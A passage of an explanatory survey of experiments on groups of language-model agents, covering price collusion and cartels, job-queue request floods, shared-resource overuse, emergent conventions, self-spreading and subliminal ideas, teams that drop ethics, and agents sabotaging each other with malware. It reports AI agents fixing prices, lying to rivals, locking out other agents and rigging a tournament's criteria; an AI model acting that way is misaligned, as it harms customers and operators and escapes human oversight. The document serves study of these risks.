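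The researchers compared two endings to the prompt. One repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Over the last 50 rounds, prices averaged 1.69 with the second ending and were even higher with the first, sometimes above the monopoly price, which costs both sellers money. The extra information about sales doesn't explain the gap, because agents with the first ending also said, 20 times out of 20 when asked, that undercutting a competitor usually sells more.

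Most of the agents' notes that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them, which suggested a motive. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs to early rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had the agent set its price again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The procedure also erased the agent's other notes, but erasing them alone would not push prices in opposite directions.

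A high price is an equilibrium only if undercutting provokes enough retaliation to outweigh the gain. In this market, a seller whose rival charges 1.92 does best by charging about 1.66, which raises its profit from 34 to 41 per round. If the rival then returned permanently to the competitive price, profits would fall to 22 per round, and undercutting would reduce the seller's total discounted profit at any discount factor above about 0.39.

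The agents' actual reactions were much milder. Even with the first ending, a price cut of 0.10 by one seller predicted a cut of only 0.01 by the other in the next round. If the first cut was permanent, the predicted response grew to about 0.02. A seller facing such a weak response could cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and earn more in that round and every later one. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with rewards and punishments. The reactions are in the right direction for that, but their size suggests that the agents kept prices high without a threat strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable. However, the estimate comes from ordinary price movements, and a rival might react more sharply to a large cut.

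Habit is a plausible alternative explanation, since business writing often warns about price wars. Results from another version of the prompt support this reading. That version told agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, which should make collusion less attractive. The average price hardly changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, and the agents' notes mentioned price wars more often. However, the prompt didn't specify how strongly to prefer earlier profit, so a mildly impatient agent could still have had reason to collude. Fish and colleagues leave open what in a model's training produces the aversion to price wars.

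### Other models and more sellers

In February 2026 the same researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first ending. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so the agents still did not compete after two years of progress in language models.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and got weaker results. With the first ending, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the second, the average price was below the competitive level, which is also a departure from equilibrium but one that favours customers. The wording therefore affected prices in this model too, but the two prompts did not both produce high prices.

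*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied the number of sellers and how patient the prompt told them to be. Prices rose with the stated discount factor, so patient agents charged more than impatient ones. This differs from the result with GPT-4, perhaps because agents can act on a number more easily than on a general preference for earlier profit. The table compares prices among patient agents with the minimum discount factor in Bertrand's model.

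| Sellers | Minimum discount factor for collusion | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.50 | 22% |
| **3** | 0.67 | 36% |
| **4** | 0.75 | 11% |
| **5** | 0.80 | 3% |

The fall from three sellers to five fits the theory, but the rise from two to three does not. Part of the rise may occur because the table measures prices relative to the competitive price, which usually falls when another seller enters. In Fish and colleagues' market, full monopoly pricing would be 31% above the competitive level with two sellers and 46% above it with three. Three sellers also took longer to settle on a price than two.

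Mixing types of agent had a stronger effect. When the researchers set a language model against a Q-learning program, an older kind of software that learns prices by trial and error, prices stayed near the competitive level for 1,000 rounds. The Q-learning program did not respond when the language model tried to price cooperatively. This result is weaker evidence about markets where sellers use different language models, because those models have learned from much of the same text. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed above the competitive level when the two sellers had different prompts, although the agent whose prompt had the second ending charged less and earned more than its rival.

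Sellers can also avoid competition without matching prices. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents set the quantities of several goods they sold, not the prices. They divided the market among themselves, which a regulator looking only for matching prices would miss.

### Warnings, damages and a new competitor

Garra also tested three ways to lower prices. A warning in the prompt reduced them but left some above the competitive level. The second method subtracted expected damages from the sellers' profits, as if a court might make them pay for the overcharge. With the first prompt ending, this brought prices close to the competitive level, and prices no longer differed clearly between the two prompts. Adding a competitor that priced at random had the largest effect.

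Even perfectly calculating sellers should respond to damages, because damages change the payoffs. They would ignore a warning, which changes only the text. The warning had some effect, which is further evidence of habit. The random competitor pushed prices below even the equilibrium for a market that includes such a competitor, so the agents reacted more strongly than their own interests required. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, and it comes from a single model.

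Asking the model beforehand cannot replace such tests. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, the answer was no. A merchant who asked in good faith and believed that answer could still end up with a pricing agent that keeps prices high.

### Sellers that can talk

Anthropic ran Bertrand games with between three and eight agents, each buying at the same wholesale price and maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors. There had not yet been time for any threat to prove credible, so the agents must have started the game with the idea of a cartel.

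When Anthropic then removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices alone don't show it, because sellers in Bertrand's competitive equilibrium also all charge the same price, equal to their cost. Judging whether the agents colluded requires knowing how far above the wholesale price they settled, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't name the models or say how many times it ran the games.

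The agents' prices could match partly because copies of one model that see the same wholesale price each add the same markup, without looking at one another's listings. An experimenter could test this by hiding the listings, or by giving one agent a different wholesale price and checking whether the others follow its price.

A forum post, *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, describes similar behaviour among bidders. All the models tested used a messaging channel to negotiate and enforce price floors, although no prompt suggested it. Each auction had only eight rounds. If the agents knew this, reasoning backwards from the last round should have led them to reject any agreement, so their collusion seems more like habit than calculation.

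### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents in these games do little besides set prices, but Vending-Bench 2, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent much more freedom. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how the agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, managing stock, suppliers and prices. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The prompt instructs each agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of the year, which does little to discourage a cartel, although it doesn't explicitly call for one.

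Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena, as Futurism reported. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this kind of behaviour, along with lying to rivals and refusing to pay refunds, to training in business skills and training in resisting hostile agents. Each aim is reasonable on its own, but together they seem to have taught the model to treat other firms as opponents and customers as a source of revenue.

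Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson writes that the behaviours then disappeared, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models. Andon Labs no longer found deception or attempts to gain power over rivals. Its account is the better evidence because Andon Labs ran the tests, and it suggests that the training made price-fixing more common but was not its only source. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because a new model differs from its predecessor in many ways.

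Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection than Opus 4.7, although additional safeguards closed the gap in practice. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, gives the missing training as the likely reason. If that is right, developers need a way to teach an agent to distrust hostile messages without also teaching it to exploit everyone it deals with.

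The improvement did not last in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Mixing models therefore did not prevent collusion in the Arena, where one willing agent could propose it in plain English. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

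Evidence that sellers formed a cartel is not enough to show how much they gained from it. In an Arena round in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 colluded with rivals and finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400, according to a summary of a press report on the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 had averaged about $11,200 over five runs when it ran the business alone. Collusion evidently did not let it earn as much as it had alone, but a single round is too little to show how much the collusion raised prices.

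### Two roads and a job queue

Collusion harms outsiders, but agents that share a resource can harm one another. Computer scientists measure this harm by the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. Drivers can choose between two roads. The first always takes one hour. The second takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it never takes longer than the first. In equilibrium everybody takes the second road and spends an hour on it. If the drivers split evenly, half would spend an hour and half 30 minutes, an average of 0.75 hours. This is the best split, since the average x² + (1 − x) is lowest at x = 0.5. The price of anarchy is 1/0.75 = 4/3.

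No driver gains by switching to the first road on their own, even though the group would gain if half of them switched. A toll worth half an hour on the second road would fix this, because drivers would then be indifferent between the roads when half used each. The loss is larger when congestion sets in suddenly. If the second road took x¹⁰ hours, the ratio would be about 3.5. Computer systems often have this kind of congestion: they run smoothly until they are nearly full, then slow sharply.

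Anthropic saw an extreme case when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Every request came from an agent trying to do its task, but an administrator would probably suspect a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a system so that nobody else can use it.

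A simple model shows that self-interest could produce such a flood. Suppose the system accepts K jobs, each worth V, and distributes them in proportion to requests. Each request costs the sender c. An agent that sends r requests while the others send S in total expects

KVr/(r + S) − cr.

Each agent stops adding requests when the next one would bring in no more than it costs, which happens at KVS/(r + S)² = c. With n identical agents, the total number of requests is KV(n − 1)/(nc). For ten agents, 117 jobs and a cost per request of 1/20,000 of a job's value, the equilibrium is about 2.1 million requests. The number of agents and the cost are invented, but a request from a background program does cost very little.

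In this equilibrium, the requests together use resources worth 90% of the jobs' value, however little each request uses. Making each request take more processor time would reduce the number of requests but not the total waste. A fee would work better, because the operator receives what the agents pay. Better still, the system could give each job a numbered place in line, so that repeating a request would not help an agent.

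Anthropic presents the flood as an example of agents failing in the same way because they are so similar. If so, the agents wrote aggressive programs because the model tends to write them, and an agent alone on the system might have done the same. Running one agent by itself would help show whether competition for slots was the cause instead, but Anthropic reports no such run. It also doesn't say how many jobs the system could have handled, so the price of anarchy can't be calculated from this run. If the limit was 117, the agents wasted requests but lost no jobs.

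### Fishing from one lake

Agents can also use up a resource that would otherwise renew itself. The best-known experiment with language models is GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published in 2024. In one version, five agents fish from a lake that holds 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches and can then discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses.

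Restraint can be an equilibrium here for much the same reason as collusion. An agent that empties the lake while the others take 10 tons each gets 60 tons once and nothing afterwards. An agent that keeps taking 10 gets a discounted total of 10/(1 − δ) tons. Restraint is at least as good when δ is 5/6 or more, as long as the others would empty the lake if an agent took more than 10 tons but left some fish. This threshold, about 0.83, is close to the 0.8 for five sellers in Bertrand's model.

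Most of the 2024 models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues traced many failures to agents that did not work out the long-term effects of their catches. The agents did considerably better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The payoffs stayed the same, so the failures came at least partly from poor reasoning rather than a conflict of interest.

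Pedro Curvo and colleagues repeated the main experiments in 2025 and confirmed that larger models could manage the resource without this prompt, while smaller ones needed it. In mixed groups, the stronger models led the weaker ones to be more restrained. Mixing models can therefore spread cooperation or disrupt it, depending on whether the agents understand one another.

Better reasoning does not always lead to restraint. In another 2025 experiment, David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents contribute to a common fund and pay to punish those who gave little. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 had great difficulty cooperating, while some conventional models cooperated consistently. An agent that reasons well may see that a shared resource needs protecting, but also that others could protect it. The models in all three experiments are now old, but Willis and Leibo's more recent tests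 suggest that large groups still have trouble sustaining cooperation.

Communication was critical to success in GovSim, and agents that could not talk overused the resource. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules for their job queues, but warns that its success would depend on the prompts and on how readily the model collaborates. It reports no results from a queue with such a forum. Agents could use a forum to agree on prices as easily as on request rates. An operator could reduce this risk by letting agents discuss only the shared resource and keeping competing sellers out of the same conversation, though Anthropic's agents matched each other's prices using only a public price list.

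## Experiments on conventions, conformity and the spread of behaviour

Sellers that match a public price list follow a common rule without discussing it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether such rules can form when agents meet only in pairs and nobody rewards agreement across the whole group.

### The naming game

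In the naming game, a player tries to say the same name as its partner. The standard version of the experiment had 24 agents, all copies of one model, and ten letters that could serve as names. At each step the software picked two agents at random, but the prompt never mentioned a group. Each agent saw the letters in a new random order, along with both players' choices and the points from its own last five games. It then chose a letter without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

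Two agents choosing at random from ten letters match 10% of the time, so most early games failed. Several letters were about equally popular for a while, then one quickly spread to every agent. This happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and more slowly with Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed on a single letter.

Agreement does not always show that a convention formed. When the agents could use the whole alphabet, they settled on A, but single agents already overwhelmingly preferred A before their first game, so the agreement came mostly from that shared preference. The list of ten letters is a better test because it left out A.

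### A group bias that single agents lack

Some letters won much more often than others, which would not be expected if all ten were equally good. This happened even in models whose individual agents showed no preference among the letters. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M and tracked how a Llama 3.1 agent chose as its memory filled up.

In its first game the agent chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically no different from a coin toss. In its second game it nearly always kept its letter if it had matched and switched if it hadn't. Averaged over the four possible memories, it chose M 48.7% of the time, which is still neutral. By the third game the average was 56.3%.

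Most of that shift comes from agents that failed twice. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time, whereas an unbiased agent would have had the same rate in both cases. The preference appears only after a history of mixed results, so a developer who tested an agent with an empty memory would miss it. In a group, such histories are common early on, and each agent that favours M makes M more likely to succeed for the next agent.

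Barrie and Törnberg objected in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that agents keep the last name that matched, which makes agreement trivial, and that models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Ashery and colleagues answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that leaked data alone cannot explain what they observed.

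The objection that the result is trivial matters little for the safety of agent groups. No instruction told the agents to keep a successful name, and a pattern can depend on interaction even when it is easy to predict. Leakage is harder to dismiss, partly because the prompt asked the model to predict a player's next move and the software treated the prediction as the move. A model trained on descriptions of such games might well predict that players stick with what works. But knowing that groups converge would not let an agent predict whether its own group will converge on Q or M. Leakage is a bigger problem for researchers who want to use agents as stand-ins for people than for operators, who have to deal with the convention wherever the habit behind it came from.

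A later study, *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), offers some indirect evidence that agreement comes from repeated play. It replaced each agent with a table giving its chance of choosing each name for every possible memory. A table cannot foresee that a group will agree, yet groups of tables behaved much like groups of the models themselves, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The probabilities could still reflect textbook knowledge.

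### Overturning a convention

Once a group agrees, no agent gains by switching alone, so the convention is stable. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable it is by adding committed agents that always used the other name. They counted the convention as overturned when 95% of recent games succeeded with the other name.

The share of committed agents needed to change a group's chosen name ranged from 2% (one of 48 Llama 3 agents) to 67% (16 of 24 Llama 2 agents), depending on the model and on which name the group started with. Llama 3.1 groups dropped their weaker name without any committed agents. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. The comparison between models is not exact, because the Llama 3 agents had a memory of three games instead of five and a different time limit.

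A simple threshold model shows why the range can be so wide. In this model, each ordinary agent in a large group uses the new name if enough of its last five partners used it.

| Partners out of five who must have used the new name | Committed share needed to convert the group |
|---|---|
| **2** | 3% |
| **3** | 17% |
| **4** | 40% |
| **5** | 80% |

If agents follow the three-out-of-five rule and 25% of the group is committed, about 10% of the ordinary agents will have met the new name at least three times, so they use it too. This raises the name's share of the whole group to 33%, then 40%, 49% and eventually 100%. With only 10% committed, the share stalls at about 11%. Modest differences in how much contrary evidence an agent needs to switch can therefore determine whether a few agents can convert a group.

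In this model, a group that has switched does not switch back if the committed share later falls from 25% to 10%, because nobody uses the old name any more. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for beliefs, which were harder to remove from a group than to keep out. The chance that an agent adopted a claim followed an S-shaped curve, which is a gradual threshold. It also depended on how plausible the claim was, how reliable its source seemed and what the agent already believed. Giving an agent a simple prior belief could make it accept nearly anything or nothing from its peers. An operator can therefore protect a group better by acting before a bad convention forms, such as one that agents invent on a shared message board.

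### Thirty agents, one branch name

In an early version of an Anthropic experiment, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a computer game at the same moment. Programmers usually work on a separate copy of the code, called a branch. Eighteen of the agents named their branches "mvp-game-loop".

The agents were not playing a game that rewarded matching, and because they all started together, they had little to copy from one another. They probably matched because they had the same model, the same prompt and the same empty project. Anthropic saw this elsewhere too. In several separate runs, agents told to write short fiction on any subject called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a group told to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although those agents could talk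 to one another, the ones with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents that choose the same branch name do little damage, but they can also make the same mistakes. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a bad decision, and the system fails if six or more do so at once. If the agents err independently, the system fails about 0.3% of the time. If they all err in the same situations, it fails 5% of the time. In both cases the agents make 1.5 mistakes on average, and testing one agent gives a 5% error rate.

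The agents' similarity also weakens the usual remedy of having one agent check another, because a copy may overlook the same flaw. Anderson therefore argues that monitors should run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. He also points out a gap in some developers' safety arguments, which is that evidence that a model has no lasting hidden goal does not rule out many instances going wrong together when they meet the same situation.

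Anthropic expects less uniformity in real deployments, where agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. This variety would reduce the risk more for agents with different owners than for thousands of copies run by a single company on one code base.

### Liars and lone witnesses

Agents that read one another's messages have to decide which to believe. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made 10 to 15 decisions about a simulated world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of this world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

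Newer Claude models were better at working out whom to trust. In the routing version, Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy as the lies became more frequent, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

A second test, called a hidden profile, had the opposite difficulty. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates. Each knows the same three points in favour of the first candidate and a different point in favour of the second. Every agent sees the first candidate ahead by three to one, but if they pool what they know, the second is ahead by four to three. The group finds the right answer only if its members share the facts that only they know and take one another's facts seriously.

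Anthropic ran 400 such decisions per model, with groups of four that discussed the options and then voted. The better option won a majority about 85% of the time in Mythos 5 groups, and 17% to 36% of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent holding all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty lay in sharing and weighing the facts. Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes in 31% of cases, so groups of some models did worse after discussion than if they had voted at random.

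Making agents more suspicious would help with the scouts but could hurt here, because an agent may be unable to tell a lie from a decisive private fact. In both cases, one source reports something that the others do not confirm. Suppose the shared evidence leaves a 20% chance that the second candidate is better, and one agent then reports a fact in that candidate's favour. An honest agent would report such a fact 90% of the time if the second candidate is better and 10% of the time if not. A liar would report it 90% of the time either way.

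If the listener assumes all agents are honest, the report raises its probability that the second candidate is better to 69%, and it switches to that candidate. If it assumes that one agent in four lies, as in the scout task, the probability rises only to 43%, and it stays with the first candidate. The listener switches only if it assumes that fewer than about 16% of agents lie. Training an agent to expect one liar in four would teach it to ignore an honest colleague who holds the decisive fact.

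Agents can avoid the trade-off between resisting a liar and believing a lone honest witness by judging each source separately instead of trusting them all equally. Mythos 5 did well on both tasks, so the two skills can improve together. Anthropic notes that people get help from institutions, such as courts that discount testimony from interested parties but still protect a lone witness. Agents usually have no reputation to lose and no colleagues who remember them. Both tests used only Anthropic's models, and no group faced a liar and a lone honest witness at once, which would test the trade-off more directly.

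### Ideas that agents pass on

An agent that believes a message may also repeat it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) divides the spread of unwanted behaviour into three processes: an agent starts it unprompted, others adopt it, and some notice and stop. The paper hypothesises that agents rarely start a harmful shortcut but readily follow one presented as someone else's established plan. Researchers who plant the behaviour in an experiment can test how readily agents adopt it and whether they stop, but not how often agents would start it unprompted.

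In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) planted ideas designed to make agents pass them on. They had a language model write and revise the messages carrying these ideas over many generations, keeping the ones that spread best. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project and one had instructions to spread a belief. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over people. An agent counted as converted only if its own notes at the end clearly promoted the belief.

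Harmless beliefs spread more easily than harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 agents. Converted Gemini agents often discussed how to win over or shut out the others. Truly harmful actions were rare. Beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who then had to persuade the rest.

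A second setting imitated a large network. Two agents met briefly, exchanged messages and then lost their memory of the conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent had written it to a file. Here the researchers also tested messages that asked for an action, from leaving an advertisement to deleting a user's files. Where the agent saved the message mattered most.

| Where the agent had saved the message | Share of carriers | Meetings in which it spread |
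|---|---|---|
| **A file loaded into its instructions every session** | 88% | 55% |
| **Another file** | 12% | 17% |

The weighted average is about 50%, so each carrier must meet just over two new agents for the message to keep spreading. If every carrier had used another file, each would need to meet about six. Agents in that row mostly failed because they never brought the message up. An operator could therefore slow the spread by preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions.

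A short warning about self-spreading ideas worked even better, making agents almost completely immune even when Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to develop messages that would get past it. Some warned agents also persuaded their partner to delete the idea. Having a task helped too, mainly because busy agents failed to pass the message on. In a simulated social network, where messages competed with unrelated posts, the method did not produce an idea that spread on its own.

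More capable models were not always less susceptible. In the paired meetings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

The ideas also changed as agents reworded them. A message about American dominance turned into one about the computers the agents ran on. The new message kept spreading, so anyone monitoring for the original belief would conclude too early that the outbreak was over.

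Many of the most successful messages used the same odd language about consciousness, resonance and networks of "nodes". These themes came largely from the model that wrote the messages rather than from selection, since newly written messages used most of them about as often. The themes may still have helped messages spread, because harmful messages without them spread less well on average.

Anderson reads the study as showing that such risks are currently easy to mitigate, but suspects it may also show how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would really arise among agents. The warning worked against messages that contained an open request to copy them, but a tempting shortcut on a shared task need not come with such a request. A general warning against other agents' suggestions might stop that too, but it would also make agents worse at working together, a trade-off that *Multi-Agent Security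 Tax* examines.

### A bias hidden in a number

Some influence is hard to see in the text. Telling a model to favour a particular number can make it more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite, even though the two have no obvious connection. Researchers call this subliminal prompting. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the effect passes from agent to agent.

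The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and chose those that most increased its preference for a given animal. They then told the first of six agents to favour one of these numbers and to spread its enthusiasm for the number. Each agent talked only to the next. Afterwards the researchers asked every agent for its favourite animal. They excluded the few conversations that had mentioned the animal by name.

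The chosen numbers made the first agent name lions 427 times as often as an agent with no prior conversation, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as often. But talking about any number changed the answers. Compared with conversations about random numbers, the chosen numbers raised the rate 20-fold in the first agent and only about twofold in the sixth. At the end of the chain, the difference from random numbers was still statistically significant for three of the ten animals.

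A test of truthfulness found a much smaller effect. Three agents discussed numbers chosen to make the model more or less accurate on questions about common misconceptions. The third agent then answered 74.2% correctly after the "truthful" numbers and 73.8% after the "deceitful" ones. With a neutral prompt and no conversation, the model scored 78.7%. The conversation therefore lowered accuracy by more than four points, while the choice of number changed it by 0.4 points. The version of *Thought Virus* listed for the ICML machine-learning conference replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the title with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits these results better.

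Weckbecker and colleagues argue that this kind of influence would get past both message filters and paraphrasing, because it does not depend on explicit instructions or exact wording. Their main experiments measure how the bias spreads but do not test either defence. A monitor could also detect that agents had an unusual preference for a number, even if it could not tell what effect the number would have. The link between number and animal is specific to each model, so a chain of different models would probably interrupt the effect.

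### Organisations that behave worse than their members

A group of agents can behave worse than its members without any deliberate interference. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of the same model with assigned roles. Ten were consultancy tasks that required a business plan for a situation in which US federal agencies had penalised real companies, such as raising a bank's profits from loans. The other two were software projects, one to recommend news articles from a set in which false stories attracted more readers, and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

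With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A language model scored the plans on a seven-point scale against principles adapted from Anthropic's published guidelines for Claude, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents also refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points after the researchers removed every refusal. Human raters, who did not know which system had written a plan, gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

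The records suggest two causes. First, a manager divided the work, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole plan. A single agent working alone always saw the whole plan. Second, as with hidden profiles, the group made little use of what only one member had noticed. When an agent objected, its colleagues ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it.

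Refusals are also less likely to stop a plan when the group leaves out agents that object. An agent that refuses half the time produces no plan in half its runs when it works alone. If six such agents decided independently and any one of them could finish the plan, all six would refuse in under 2% of runs. Six copies of one model would all refuse more often than this because their decisions are correlated, but one willing copy would still be enough to finish the plan.

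Reviewers did not solve the problem. In one run of the news project, the reviewer approved an agent's method that maximised false stories, although the reviewer's own algorithm was more balanced. The gap also changed little across 90 variations in the consultancy's size, structure and roles.

People designed these teams, but nobody told them to drop ethical constraints, and the same model kept to those constraints when it worked alone. It is less clear how much the agents influenced one another. An agent that sees only a spreadsheet may ignore the ethics of a plan because it doesn't know the plan. Giving every member the full brief while keeping the division of labour would help separate the effect of missing information from that of social pressure.

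A newer model reduced the problem in two of the three settings. The table shows how much lower teams scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| **News recommendation** | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the news project, Opus 4.5 was more careful both alone and in a team, so the gap between the two stayed the same. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a team. In the paper's revised title, AI organisations "can be" less aligned than individual agents, where the first version had "are".

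## Experiments with agents that share computers and code

The agents in those organisations worked on a single plan that somebody had divided among them. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for harmful behaviour, has also studied groups that had to work out for themselves how to get along. Each agent had its own computer and could run any command the machine would accept. Nobody could list the possible actions in advance, so the researchers had no payoff table to compare the agents' behaviour with.

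### Three agents, one program, three languages

In one experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. One agent had to rewrite it in Go, another in Rust and the third in TypeScript. The backend sat on a fourth machine that all three could reach, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model. A behaviour seen in real use led Anthropic to run the experiment, but it doesn't describe that case.

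All the models quickly assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, ran programs that kept shutting down the others' work, and disguised their code as another agent's. Some of this code copied itself, and Anthropic calls it malware.

The sabotage was emergent behaviour, because nobody instructed the agents to commit it and an agent working alone would have had nobody to sabotage. But other agents may not have been needed to provoke it. A simple script that restored the Python version every few minutes might have provoked the same response, and a trial with such a script would show how much the escalation depended on opponents that fought back.

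Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended.

| Ending | What it required |
|---|---|
| **Force** | One agent locked the others out |
| **Passivity** | All but one agent refused to go on |
| **Truce** | All the agents agreed to stand down or to settle the dispute in some other way |
| **Unsettled** | The agents reached none of these endings |

With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the truces, the agents left notes apologising to one another, removed their malicious code and asked a human to step in.

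The 98% describes only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. On a real server, the damage might have reached customers before the reversal. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also take forceful action sooner. The 120 episodes are enough to measure the rate precisely, but they all repeat one situation.

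### Why force is tempting

A simple game shows how such a fight can start. Suppose each agent gets a payoff of 3 if its own language is used, and a fight lowers all three agents' payoffs by 1. If they all ask a human to choose, each has a one-in-three chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 1. An agent that locks the others out while they wait gets 3. If all three attack, each has an expected payoff of 1 − 1 = 0, while an agent that holds back as the other two fight gets −1. Each agent does better by attacking whatever the others do, but all three do worse if they all attack than if they all ask, so this is a three-player prisoner's dilemma.

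If each agent also cares about the harm it does to a colleague's work, and this lowers the value of attacking by 2.5, then locking the others out is worth 0.5, less than the 1 it expects from asking. Holding back is then better whatever the others do, so nobody attacks.

Anthropic explains the older models' escalation mainly by their repeated failure to consider the others' goals. The game suggests that an agent might instead understand its opponents but give their interests too little weight. One Mythos Preview agent noted that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", but thought this could still be better than an endless fight that made the system unusable. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by telling all three agents at the start that the others have legitimate, conflicting instructions. If the older models still fought, a lack of understanding could not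 be the main cause.

The agents could also fight because at least some of them held administrator rights on the shared machine. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency response team, attributes the fighting to conflicting instructions combined with a lack of strict controls on behaviour. Anthropic varied the model but not the agents' rights, so its results cannot show how much tighter permissions would have helped. Operators still have good reason to tighten permissions, since an agent without the right to change another agent's account cannot lock it out.

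### A tournament that the users never approved

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament. They measured how well the program performed in each language, and the winner kept the backend.

The tournament result, like the coin toss between two agents that needed the same machine, was a public signal of who should go ahead. But the agent that lost the coin toss did better by waiting, whereas a tournament loser that cared only about its own instruction would have done better by resuming the fight. The losers conceded, so they probably also valued something else, such as a working program or keeping to an agreement.

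The tournament was also less neutral than a coin toss. In one episode, the Rust agent looked for criteria that the others would accept but that would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost and gave up the task their users had set.

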